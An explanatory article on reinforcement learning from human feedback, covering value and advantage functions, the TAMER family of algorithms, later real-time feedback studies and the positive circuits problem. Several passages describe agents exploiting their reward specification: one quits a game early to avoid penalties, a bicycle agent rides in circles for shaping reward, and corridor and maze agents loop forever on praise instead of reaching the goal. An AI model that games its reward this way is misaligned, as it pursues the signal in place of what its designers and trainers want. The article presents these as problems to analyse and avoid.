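# Learning Reward Functions from Human Feedback in Sequential Decision Making

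## Reward, value and advantage, and what changes when a person gives the signal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, called the reward, after each one. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Usually a designer writes the rule that produces the rewards before learning starts. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also built agents that learn from people's reactions. A person watches the agent and praises or scolds it, or picks the better of two recordings of its behaviour, and an algorithm turns those reactions into a way of acting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this approach later played a decisive part in training large language models.

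Pressing a button turns a person's judgement that an action is "good" into a number, but it is hard to decide what that number measures. Reinforcement learning has at least four quantities that could make an action good, and an algorithm has to treat each differently. An algorithm designed for the wrong one can learn the wrong behaviour even when the feedback is sound. The four quantities are easiest to see in a task with an ordinary reward and no human feedback.

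### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions it can take, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after a given action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ (gamma) from 0 to 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of what comes next. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

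A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses. For every state it gives the probability of each action. An agent that follows a policy collects a sequence of rewards, and its return is the sum of that sequence with later rewards weighted down:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Only the immediate reward matters when γ is 0, while at 1 a reward a thousand steps away counts just as much. An optimal policy has the highest expected return any policy can achieve.

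Two functions keep track of expected return. The state value V^π(s) is the return to expect from state s when the agent follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the return to expect when the agent first takes action a, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equations tie them together. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, write them as

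V^π(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) Q^π(s, a)

Q^π(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)]

The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The value of an action is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. For an optimal policy (marked with a star), the average becomes a maximum, so V∗(s) is the largest Q∗(s, a) among the actions available in s. An agent that knows Q∗ can act optimally without planning by taking the action with the highest value, while an agent that knows only R still has to work out where each action leads.

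The advantage is the difference between the two values, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). It measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. For an optimal policy, no action has an advantage above zero, and the best actions have exactly zero.

### Three cells and a goal

Suppose, for example, that an agent can step left or right in a corridor of three cells, numbered from left to right, with a goal just past cell 3. Each step gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the task ends at the goal. If the agent steps left in cell 1, it hits the wall and stays in place, but still receives the −1.

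Working back from the goal, whose value is 0, gives the optimal values. A step right from cell 3 earns −1 and ends the task, so V∗(3) = −1. A step right from cell 2 earns −1 and leads to cell 3, so V∗(2) = −1 − 1 = −2. In the same way, V∗(1) = −3. A step left from cell 3 earns −1 and leads to cell 2, so its action value is −1 − 2 = −3. Its advantage is −3 − (−1) = −2, because the agent uses one step moving left and another moving back. A step left from cell 2 has an action value of −4, so its advantage is also −2. In cell 1 the bump wastes only one step, so moving left has an action value of −4 and an advantage of −1. Stepping right has an advantage of 0 in every cell.

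The immediate reward is −1 for all six combinations of cell and action, so it does not distinguish a good step from a bad one.

### Teaching without a reward function

A coded reward, also called an environment reward, is a reward function that a designer writes and gives to the agent. Writing a good one is harder than the corridor example suggests. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what the right function would be for a household robot or a car in city traffic. The failures they collect include an agent that left its game early to avoid negative rewards. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, give the example of driving, where one wants to stay on the road, avoid obstacles and go fast all at once.

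Many people who could not write a reward function for driving can still tell good driving from bad. Knox and Stone argue that judging a performance takes less thought than giving one, and that people can judge performances of tasks they cannot demonstrate themselves, such as flying a helicopter. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the teacher to a sports coach, who typically cannot match the athlete but whose comments still help.

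People give feedback to the agent in a few standard forms. In evaluative feedback, a person called the trainer praises or criticises the agent while it acts, as when a dog's owner says "good" the moment the dog sits. In a comparison, an annotator usually judges which of two segments is better, where a segment is a short recorded stretch of states and actions. A rating is a single score for the whole behaviour, like the stars a passenger gives after a taxi ride, so it doesn't show which part lowered the score.

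Human ratings may follow a coded reward only loosely. In a study with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that people frequently gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. The paper interprets this as a sign of preferences that the coded reward leaves out. Some of the variation could equally come from inconsistent rating, and eight participants are too few to tell.

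Formally, the agent now faces a decision process with states, actions and transitions but no reward function. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, borrow the notation MDP\R for an MDP with its reward function R removed. They remove R so that the trainer alone determines what counts as good behaviour. An obvious way to complete the MDP is to fit a function to the human signals and use it as the reward function, which is then called a learned reward. Knox and Stone (2014) do this in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Whether the fitted function behaves like a reward depends on what the person was expressing.

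### Coded reward and human signal

A coded reward defines the task. It is fixed, comes at every step (even if it is zero), and leaves the agent to work out the long-term consequences. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use it to specify *what* they want achieved, never *how*. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one that is also rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them while losing the game. The corridor's reward of −1 per step follows the same advice, since it favours a quick exit without specifying that the agent should go right.

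A human signal is evidence about what somebody wants, which exists independently of the signal. Knox and Stone (2014) distinguish the task objective, which the trainer has in mind and will use to judge the result, from the learning objective, which the algorithm maximises. Their article contains many cases in which an agent does very well on the learning objective but badly on the task.

The signal is also sparse. Knox and Stone's 2009 algorithm makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have looked away, or may have been satisfied and stopped giving feedback altogether. Silence therefore differs from a coded reward of zero. The signal arrives late, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. The robot they trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a button press referred to a decision about six to 24 steps earlier.

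Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, describe further differences. People change their standards as they teach. For example, someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on the wall first rewards it for approaching the wall, and later only for touching the circle. People also react to what they think is about to happen. An owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake is trying to stop the dog from eating it. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 15 of 18 people rewarded a simulated kitchen agent for objects it had not yet touched.

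Mathematically, the most important difference is that a person may already have weighed an action's long-term consequences. In checkers, a coded reward is typically zero until the game ends, but a human trainer can object to a move that loses no piece now because they see where it leads. If trainers do this reliably, their feedback already includes the future consequences that an agent with a coded reward has to calculate using the Bellman equations, and Knox and Stone conclude that the trainer's signal is "not an exact replacement" for a reward function. *Design Principles* conjectures that trainers weigh consequences in this way, and cites the success of one Tetris-playing agent as support. The conjecture is plausible for checkers, though foreseeing consequences is difficult for a trainer who does not know the task well.

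### Two meanings of "shaping"

The word "shaping" causes confusion here because two research traditions use it differently. In animal learning research, where B. F. Skinner developed the idea, shaping means reinforcing successively better approximations of the desired behaviour. Interactive shaping, which means teaching an agent by giving it evaluative feedback as it acts, takes its name from this usage.

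In reinforcement learning the word more often means adding a supplement F to an existing reward R, to speed up learning. The agent trains on R + F while the designer still judges it by R alone, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The supplement can backfire. In a well-known case that Bahrpeyma retells, an agent on a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles collecting it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which supplements are safe. One assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and sets

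F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

This potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Supplements of any other form can change them unless one assumes more about the task.

In the corridor, let each cell's potential be its optimal value, −3, −2 and −1, with 0 at the goal. The formula then adds +1 to the reward for a step right, −1 for a step left from cell 2 or 3, and 0 for the bump. Every step already has a reward of −1, so the totals are 0, −2 and −1, which are the optimal advantages from before. They match because R + γV∗(s′) − V∗(s) is by definition Q∗ minus V∗ wherever an action has only one possible outcome. So an agent that received exact optimal advantages and treated them as rewards would still learn an optimal policy.

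### Four readings of the same signal

Suppose the agent in the corridor is a beginner that chooses each step by flipping a fair coin. The Bellman equations then give the states values of −12, −10 and −6. The table lists the beginner's advantages alongside the other quantities.

| Cell and action | Reward | Optimal action value | Advantage over the coin-flipper | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
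| 1, right | −1 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| 1, left | −1 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| 2, right | −1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |
| 2, left | −1 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| 3, right | −1 | −1 | +5 | 0 |
| 3, left | −1 | −3 | −5 | −2 |

A trainer watches the beginner step right and says "good". If that "good" is a reward, the agent should add it to the other rewards it receives over time. Several early systems treated feedback this way. Knox and Stone mention Cobot, a software agent that operated in an online social world and fed people's reactions into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

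If we treat feedback as an action value, the trainer has already added up the future rewards, and the agent should take the highest-scoring action. TAMER, Knox and Stone's framework for learning to predict a trainer's feedback, works this way. *APPLE* (2021), a paper on robot navigation, describes such feedback as the payoff to expect from the current behaviour, provided that the agent does what the trainer wants from then on. These values rank actions within one state but can mislead when used to compare actions across states. For example, a step left in cell 3 and a step right in cell 1 both score −3, though only one is a mistake.

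MacGlashan and colleagues interpret feedback as the advantage under the agent's current policy. The trainer says "good" because the step is better than what this agent usually does. The advantage column is the only one with positive numbers and the only one that depends on the learner. Once the agent always steps right, the +1, +3 and +5 all shrink to zero, and a trainer of this kind stops giving feedback.

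The remaining candidate is the optimal advantage, where praise means "no mistake" and criticism indicates how bad the mistake was. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adopts a version of it, in which positive feedback means that the trainer expects an advantage of zero relative to the action the agent currently estimates to be best. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument that people's preferences between language-model outputs reflect regret, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best available. Its reason is that people judge a decision against the alternatives they imagine.

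A trainer with a two-button remote cannot send −3 or +5, so a single press cannot reveal which column the trainer has in mind. The algorithm's designer has to assume one, and that assumption determines what the agent does with the numbers. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action goes right on any of the last three columns, but the reward column gives it no basis for choosing. An agent that adds up the numbers over time does well with the reward column, but if it adds up plain praise, it may get a higher total by going back for more than by finishing. Comparisons need the same kind of assumption, because the usual methods model the probability of preferring one segment as a logistic function of the difference in some score, and somebody has to choose the score. A person may also use different quantities for different kinds of signal. *MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns from several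 types of feedback together, simulates comparisons using the average reward in each segment and a person's decision to stop the agent using the agent's accumulated regret.

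## Feedback as a label on a single action

An algorithm can treat a trainer's praise as a judgment of what the agent has just done, without adding it up over time. TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") works this way. A TAMER agent learns to predict how the trainer would react to each available action, then takes the action with the best predicted reaction. Knox and Stone published a first version in 2008, for tasks slow enough that a person can react to every action, and extended it to faster tasks in 2009.

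### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone suppose that the trainer has a function H in mind, which assigns a number to every combination of state s and action a. The agent sees only occasional button presses, and builds an estimate Ĥ from them. At every time step it does the following:

1. It reads the feedback h that the trainer has given since the last step, for example +1 for one key and −1 for another.
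2. If there was any feedback, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the action it has just taken, and adjusts Ĥ to make that error smaller. If the trainer was silent, Ĥ stays as it is.
3. It observes the new state, computes Ĥ for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

In the original experiments, Ĥ was a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the situation. Each update changes every weight by the product of the error, the feature's value and a small constant called the step size. For Tetris, Knox and Stone described each placement of a piece by how it would change the board. Suppose one feature counts covered gaps. When the trainer criticises a placement that covers two gaps, the weight on that feature falls. The predicted feedback then falls for every placement that would cover gaps, including placements on boards the trainer has never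 seen. A single press can therefore change the agent's behaviour in many situations.

The third step includes no random exploration. This is unusual, because a learner that always takes the action with the highest prediction can get stuck, but here the trainer prevents that. If the predictions for three actions are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the agent takes the first. If the trainer dislikes it and keeps pressing the negative key, the prediction for that action eventually drops below 0.1, and the agent tries the second. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their tasks, but they add that the agent needs another way to explore when there are good actions the trainer doesn't know about.

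### From an attentive trainer to supervised learning

The argument for TAMER has two premises about the trainer. The first is that an attentive trainer judges actions with their long-term effects already counted. Suppose a Tetris piece lands so that it covers a gap. The placement does no immediate harm, but a person who knows the game can see that it will block a row later, and presses the negative key within a second or so. The second premise is that feedback comes soon after the behaviour it concerns. If both hold, each signal is a label on a recent state and action, much as "cat" is a label on a photograph. The agent can then learn to predict the labels by supervised learning, for which researchers have many well-tested tools, and it doesn't have to work out which of hundreds of earlier actions led to a win.

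The same conclusion follows from the Bellman equation for action values:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

With γ at 0, the second term disappears and Q(s, a) = R(s, a). If we replace R with Ĥ, then Ĥ is both a learned reward and an action value, and picking the action with the highest Ĥ is the optimal policy for that reward. TAMER is thus reinforcement learning with γ set to 0. An agent with a coded reward would usually do badly with γ at 0, as in the corridor example. TAMER can ignore future rewards only because the trainer has already considered an action's later consequences when giving feedback.

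Each premise can fail. A trainer who doesn't understand the task may praise a move that leads to trouble 20 steps later, and TAMER cannot detect the mistake. Knox and Stone leave to future work tasks in which nobody could judge the behaviour promptly because it is sometimes hidden or its results arrive late. H may also change, because people raise their standards as the agent improves, so Knox and Stone recommend learning methods that update continually and give recent feedback more weight.

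What Ĥ has to get right is fairly modest. The agent only compares actions available in the same state, so Knox and Stone ask that

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

If the trainer values two actions at +1 and −1, predictions of 0.1 and −0.05 are far off but lead to the same choice. When the values are close, even small errors can lead to the wrong choice. If the trainer's values are 0.50 and 0.45 and the model swaps them, each prediction is off by only 0.05, but the swap leads to the worse action.

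This condition also lets TAMER work whether the trainer's feedback expresses action values or either kind of advantage, since all three rank the two actions the same way in every cell of the corridor table. This no longer holds when feedback on the same action changes with the agent's skill. Ĥ then follows the latest feedback, and the agent can lose a behaviour it has learned, as MacGlashan and colleagues found on a robot.

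### Sharing one button press among several steps

In Tetris, a whole placement counts as one action, and the agent makes less than one placement per second, so trainers can respond to each one. The 2009 paper's other task was mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley between two steep hills has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach the top. There the agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to respond to each one.

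Knox and Stone assume that each press is aimed at one particular step, though the agent can't know which. They choose a probability distribution for the trainer's reaction delay. The credit for a step is the probability that the trainer was reacting to something that happened during that step, and the credits for all recent steps add up to 1. Their distributions give no probability to delays under 0.2 seconds, since people can't react that quickly. For mountain car, they treat every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

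Suppose the trainer presses the positive key just as a step ends, and every step lasts 0.15 seconds. The delay range is 0.4 seconds long, so each step's credit is its overlap with that range divided by 0.4.

| When the step took place (seconds before the press) | Overlap with 0.2 to 0.6 | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 to 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
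| 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 to 0.60 | none | 0 |

The algorithm mixes the features of the three middle steps in these proportions, predicts the feedback for the mixture, and compares the prediction with the +1 it received. Suppose each step has a single feature of its own with value 1, all predictions start at 0, and the step size is 0.2. The error is then 1, so the predictions rise by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for the most recent of the three steps and by 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075 for each of the other two.

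If the trainer meant only the middle one, 62.5% of the credit has gone to the wrong steps. Knox and Stone expected such errors to matter little because the credit stays among recent events. That is reasonable for mountain car, where neighbouring steps are often the same push in nearly the same place. It would be less safe in a task where a good action and a bad one often come a fraction of a second apart. The method also credits only past actions, so if a trainer reacts to something the agent seems about to do, the credit goes to whatever the agent did before.

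### Tetris and mountain car

Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained mountain car agents, using two keys on a keyboard. At least a quarter of each group could not program. Knox and Stone told the trainers how performance would be scored, by lines cleared in Tetris and by time to the goal in mountain car, but nothing about the learning algorithm or its features. Those scores were the tasks' coded rewards, which the TAMER agents never received.

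The Tetris trainers practised for two runs, and in their third run, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could teach the agent to play any better. Knox and Stone's own attempt with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values from a coded reward, reached about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. Another published method needed 120 games to reach 50 lines.

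With enough games, however, the best methods without a trainer did far better. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects whole policies, reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, although it had learned nothing in the first 500. TAMER's advantage was in the first few games. Counting games also slightly favors TAMER, since the total excludes the trainers' two practice runs.

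In mountain car, each person trained three agents for 20 episodes each (an episode is one attempt to reach the top), and the first agent counted as practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with two Sarsa(λ) agents, one tuned to do well over three episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the Sarsa agent tuned for three episodes throughout. They beat the one tuned for 20 during the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally well. Agents taught by the five best trainers always beat both Sarsa agents, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the one tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

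These studies support the claim that untrained people can teach an agent quickly without a coded reward. They are weaker evidence that trainers judge long-term effects, because the experiments did not vary how far ahead a trainer had to look.

### Deep TAMER

A weighted sum of features works only if someone has chosen good features, which is hard when the agent sees only screen pixels. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the sum with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The agent's state was the two latest screen images, 51,200 numbers in all.

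Fifteen minutes of feedback was too little to train a large network from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues trained part of it before collecting any feedback. This part was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, and it was trained on screens from random play. It reduced each state to 100 numbers, so human feedback only had to train a small network on top. The program stored each piece of feedback in a buffer and reused it many times. It updated the network from the buffer every 10 steps, while new feedback arrived only about once every 25 steps.

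They handled delay differently from the 2009 algorithm. For each step that might have been the target, the network makes a separate prediction, and training reduces

credit × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

This pulls the prediction for every candidate step towards the full value of h, more strongly where the credit is higher. The delay range was 0.2 to 4 seconds, so at about 20 steps per second, one press applied to roughly 76 steps, each with about 1.3% of the credit.

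Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine trainers finished with an agent that bowled better than they did. Another five people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, but those agents learned nothing useful. Two leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, which learned from the game's score, also failed when given 15 minutes, and published results show that they still failed after 50 to 100 million steps.

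The 15 minutes don't include training the autoencoder, which needed a simulator. Bowling also fits TAMER's assumptions unusually well, because the player sees the result of each ball before throwing the next, and the trainer hardly has to look ahead.

### Real-time feedback since Deep TAMER

Later systems changed how people express their judgement and how the algorithm uses it. Of these, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) has the largest set of human data, collected from 50 adults with no knowledge of the tasks or algorithms. Participants gave a continuous score at every step by moving a mouse over a scale while the agent acted, rather than by pressing keys. *GUIDE* shifted all scores back by a fixed delay (two seconds in Bowling and one second in two maze games) instead of using a distribution of delays.

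GUIDE also gives up TAMER's central assumption and treats feedback as a reward. It adds each human score to the coded reward and maximises the sum over time, with γ at 0.99. A second network learns to imitate the participant and takes over after 10 minutes. In Bowling, all the methods performed similarly. In the mazes, where the agent had to find a treasure or catch a moving opponent, GUIDE's success rate across all 50 participants was up to 40 points higher than that of a modernised Deep TAMER. This comparison doesn't show whether feedback works better as a reward than as a label, because GUIDE's agents also received the coded reward for reaching the target, while the Deep TAMER agents had only the human scores.

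In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the scores from those 50 people without recruiting anyone new. They found that participants often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times, which is a problem for any method that fits the scores directly. They therefore compared pairs of clips within each run of 10 consecutive scored clips, about five seconds of play, and recorded only which clip scored higher. They treated differences under 5% of the scale as ties. A model fitted to these comparisons supplied the reward once the person had left.

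For the 15 participants who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, this worked better than GUIDE's imitation of the scores. Across all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze. When Ji and Chen let the 50 participants' models vote on each comparison, the resulting agents did best in all three games, and in both mazes they beat agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts. Like TAMER's condition for success, the method relies on order rather than exact values, but it orders moments a few seconds apart, whereas TAMER needs the order of actions within one state.

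Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, inferred feedback from brain activity rather than asking people to give it deliberately. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to measure changes in blood flow in the brain, to record 21 people aged 19 to 27 as they watched or steered a simulated robot arm moving a cube. A decoder used the recordings to estimate whether the robot's latest action had been good, and the researchers trained the robot on this estimate together with the ordinary coded reward.

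The robot learned faster when the researchers added the estimate to the action value than when they left it out. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference. The gains shrank when they deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, so the signal itself seems to have been responsible. This is one of the few experiments to feed the same human signal into an algorithm both as a reward and as an action value, and the result supports TAMER's view of feedback, but only weakly. Santaniello and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that changing the action value influences the policy most directly. They averaged only five training runs per condition, and they had trained the decoder to match a near-optimal policy's assessment of each action, which may differ from what the participants thought. The robot also learned from recordings rather than live feedback.

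### The trainer's workload and the missing goal

With γ at 0, the agent doesn't carry what it learns about one step back to earlier steps. Praise for reaching the goal teaches it only the last step, so the trainer has to teach the step before that separately. Generalising between similar states helps, but Knox and Stone concede in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that the trainer is "forced to micromanage the agent's behavior".

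One response is to ask for help less often. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) had a simulated robot arm request help only when its progress stalled or reversed. It learned to pick up a cube every time with about half as many requests as an arm that always asked. An arm that asked at random moments did equally well with slightly fewer requests, so the timing rule brought no visible benefit in this simple task. A program rather than a person provided the help, and it supplied the correct action, which is more informative than praise or blame.

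The other drawback appears when the surroundings change. Suppose a trainer teaches a robot to get from a hallway to a kitchen, which is three steps away through the left door and six through the right. After some praise and criticism, Ĥ in the hallway is 0.8 for left and −0.5 for right. Then somebody locks the left door. The kitchen has not moved, but the robot keeps trying the left door because Ĥ records which action the trainer liked and does not represent the kitchen as a goal. The trainer has to criticise "left" until Ĥ for left falls below −0.5, and then teach every unfamiliar step of the longer route.

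An agent with a coded reward of −1 per step until it reaches the kitchen, and a map that shows the locked door, could work out alone that going left never ends the penalties, while going right ends them after six steps. It could also find a shortcut that its designer never noticed. A TAMER agent can outperform its trainer, as the Bowling agents did, because people can recognise a better throw than they can make. But the trainer's feedback doesn't teach it to prefer a route that the trainer wouldn't recognise as good.

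A learned reward that represented the goal instead of the route would have to favour arriving at the kitchen, and it would affect a choice made in the hallway only if γ were above 0. Knox and Stone later tested human feedback with high values of γ and found some evidence that people can communicate a goal's location this way.

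## Feedback as a reward added up over time

With γ above 0, the trainer's signals go into the Bellman equation exactly where a coded reward would:

Q(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Ĥ is the feedback TAMER predicts, and the value of the next state is a discounted sum of further predictions. The agent's learned behavior therefore depends on the total feedback along each route. A designer can penalize every delay, as the corridor's −1 per step does, but human trainers tend to give feedback that rewards delay.

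### Trainers praise more than they criticise

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could send a signal between −1 and +1 at any time by dragging the mouse. The standard Q-learning algorithm treated each signal as a reward, with γ at 0.75. The algorithm also received a coded penalty of −0.04 at every step that didn't reach the goal, and −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven.

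Knox and Stone report that 69.8% of the signals over the whole study were positive. Even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was mostly doing the wrong thing, 16 of the 18 people praised more often than they criticised. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest two reasons. First, people may treat the agent as a social being that needs encouragement, and a few participants said they thought it would learn better from praise. Second, people may give up on criticism because they see no immediate effect. Q-learning lowers the value of an action in one state, so the trainer sees no change until the agent returns to that state.

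Knox and Stone found an even stronger bias in two TAMER studies, one with 27 Tetris trainers and one with 19 mountain car trainers. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more total praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Good performance doesn't explain this, because eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their agents could not clear 10 lines in a game. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), a paper on training robots with TAMER, still treats the bias as a problem for the algorithm to overcome.

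In this study, people also rewarded objects the agent, Sophie, had not yet touched, apparently to suggest what it should pick up. The instructions had described these signals as feedback, and Q-learning credited them to whatever Sophie had just done. Thomaz and Breazeal had expected people to tire of giving feedback, but the number of signals per action rose over the first three quarters of the session. Many participants said they gave more once they saw that it helped.

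Thomaz and Breazeal responded by separating guidance from reward. In their modified game, a right-click marks an object, and the agent picks its next action from those that involve the object. The agent also looks at each object it might use before it acts, so the trainer can see when it is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) reports a second user study in which adding guidance significantly improved learning on several measures. A separate channel keeps suggestions out of the reward but doesn't make the remaining feedback any less positive.

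### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

Suppose a trainer in the three-cell corridor gives +1 whenever the agent steps right and −0.5 whenever it steps left. This feedback is correct in every cell, and a TAMER agent trained on it would walk straight to the goal.

Now let the agent add up the feedback. In cell 3, a step right earns +1 and ends the task. A step left costs 0.5, but the agent can then step right from cell 2 for +1, which brings it back to cell 3, where it can start again. The return from circling forever is

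−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

Circling beats leaving when this is greater than 1, which means γ² + γ > 1.5. That happens once γ exceeds about 0.82.

| γ | Return from leaving | Return from circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited |

With no discounting, each lap adds another 0.5, so no finite reward for reaching the goal would make the agent leave. At γ = 0.99, the reward for the last step would have to exceed 24.6, compared with 1 for an ordinary good step. The agent circles only because the trainer praises right more strongly than they criticise left. Every lap contains one step of each, so the trainer could solve the problem by making the criticism as strong as the praise.

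Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a loop of states and actions whose total reward is above zero. The simulated bicycle went round in circles because its designer's supplementary reward had created one. Knox and Stone worry that human trainers create positive circuits without meaning to, in any task where the agent can retrace its steps.

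Earlier researchers may have been avoiding the problem without knowing it. Designers who use a coded reward rarely set γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone looked at six earlier projects that used human reward, writing to some of the researchers for unpublished settings. Five had used values between 0.7 and 0.9, including Cobot, which used 0.7. The sixth used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% as much as an immediate one.

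### The same feedback at 15 discount factors

Knox and Stone first tested the idea on existing feedback from the 19 mountain car trainers, fitting a fixed reward model to each trainer's records. A reinforcement learning algorithm then learned from each model for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 values of γ. An episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 episodes with any of the 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. The same happened with 18 of the models at γ = 0.99. The algorithm was still learning, since with every model it collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each was repeating roughly the same loop. Agents often performed well early in training and then got worse, as one would expect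 if they took some time to discover the loop.

Because the feedback was the same at every γ, differences between trainers cannot explain the result. However, the trainers had been teaching TAMER agents, which use only immediate feedback, so the trainers might have responded differently to a car that kept circling in front of them.

### VI-TAMER and live trainers

For a live test, Knox and Stone needed an agent that could keep up with a reward function that changes whenever the trainer presses a key. They built VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's reward model with value iteration, a standard way of calculating state values when the agent knows where each action leads. Three processes run alongside each other:

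1. TAMER shares each key press among the agent's recent steps and updates Ĥ.
2. Value iteration goes through all the states again and again, replacing each state's value V(s) with the largest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) over the available actions.
3. At each time step, the agent takes the action with the largest value of that same expression.

The task was a maze-like grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. The agent moved every 0.8 seconds, and value iteration updated every cell about 40 times between moves, so a key press could affect the agent's plans across the whole grid within a few steps. The agent was therefore always close to optimal for the feedback it had received. If it failed at the task, the cause was the learning objective rather than slow learning.

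Knox and Stone recruited trainers online and asked them to teach the robot to find water as fast as possible, using one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). Training ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, the groups with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 trainers, respectively.

Success fell as γ rose. Judging by the significance tests that Knox and Stone report, all 10 agents reached the goal five times at γ = 0, seven of eight did at 0.7, five of 10 at 0.9 and one of seven at 1. With groups this small, the drop from 0 to 0.7 could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 0 to 1 is very unlikely to be (p = 0.0006).

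The reason is that 35 of the 42 trained reward models (83.3%) contained at least one positive circuit, which can be confirmed in a grid by checking every loop. An agent that maximised undiscounted reward under any of those 35 models would never go to the water.

### Do trainers adapt?

Trainers shifted toward punishment when γ was high, as one might expect of people who see the robot going in circles and punish it until it stops. All 10 trainers at γ = 0 gave more reward than punishment, while most of those at 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment than reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to reward and "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

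Half of the trainers whose feedback was negative overall still created a positive circuit. This can happen because the agent can avoid the places where it was punished. In the corridor, a trainer who harshly criticises bumping into the wall in cell 1 may give more criticism than praise, yet the loop between cells 2 and 3 still yields positive reward. At every value of γ, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than any of those that did. Part of the shift towards punishment among successful trainers may therefore be a selection effect, since only the harsher trainers could succeed at high γ.

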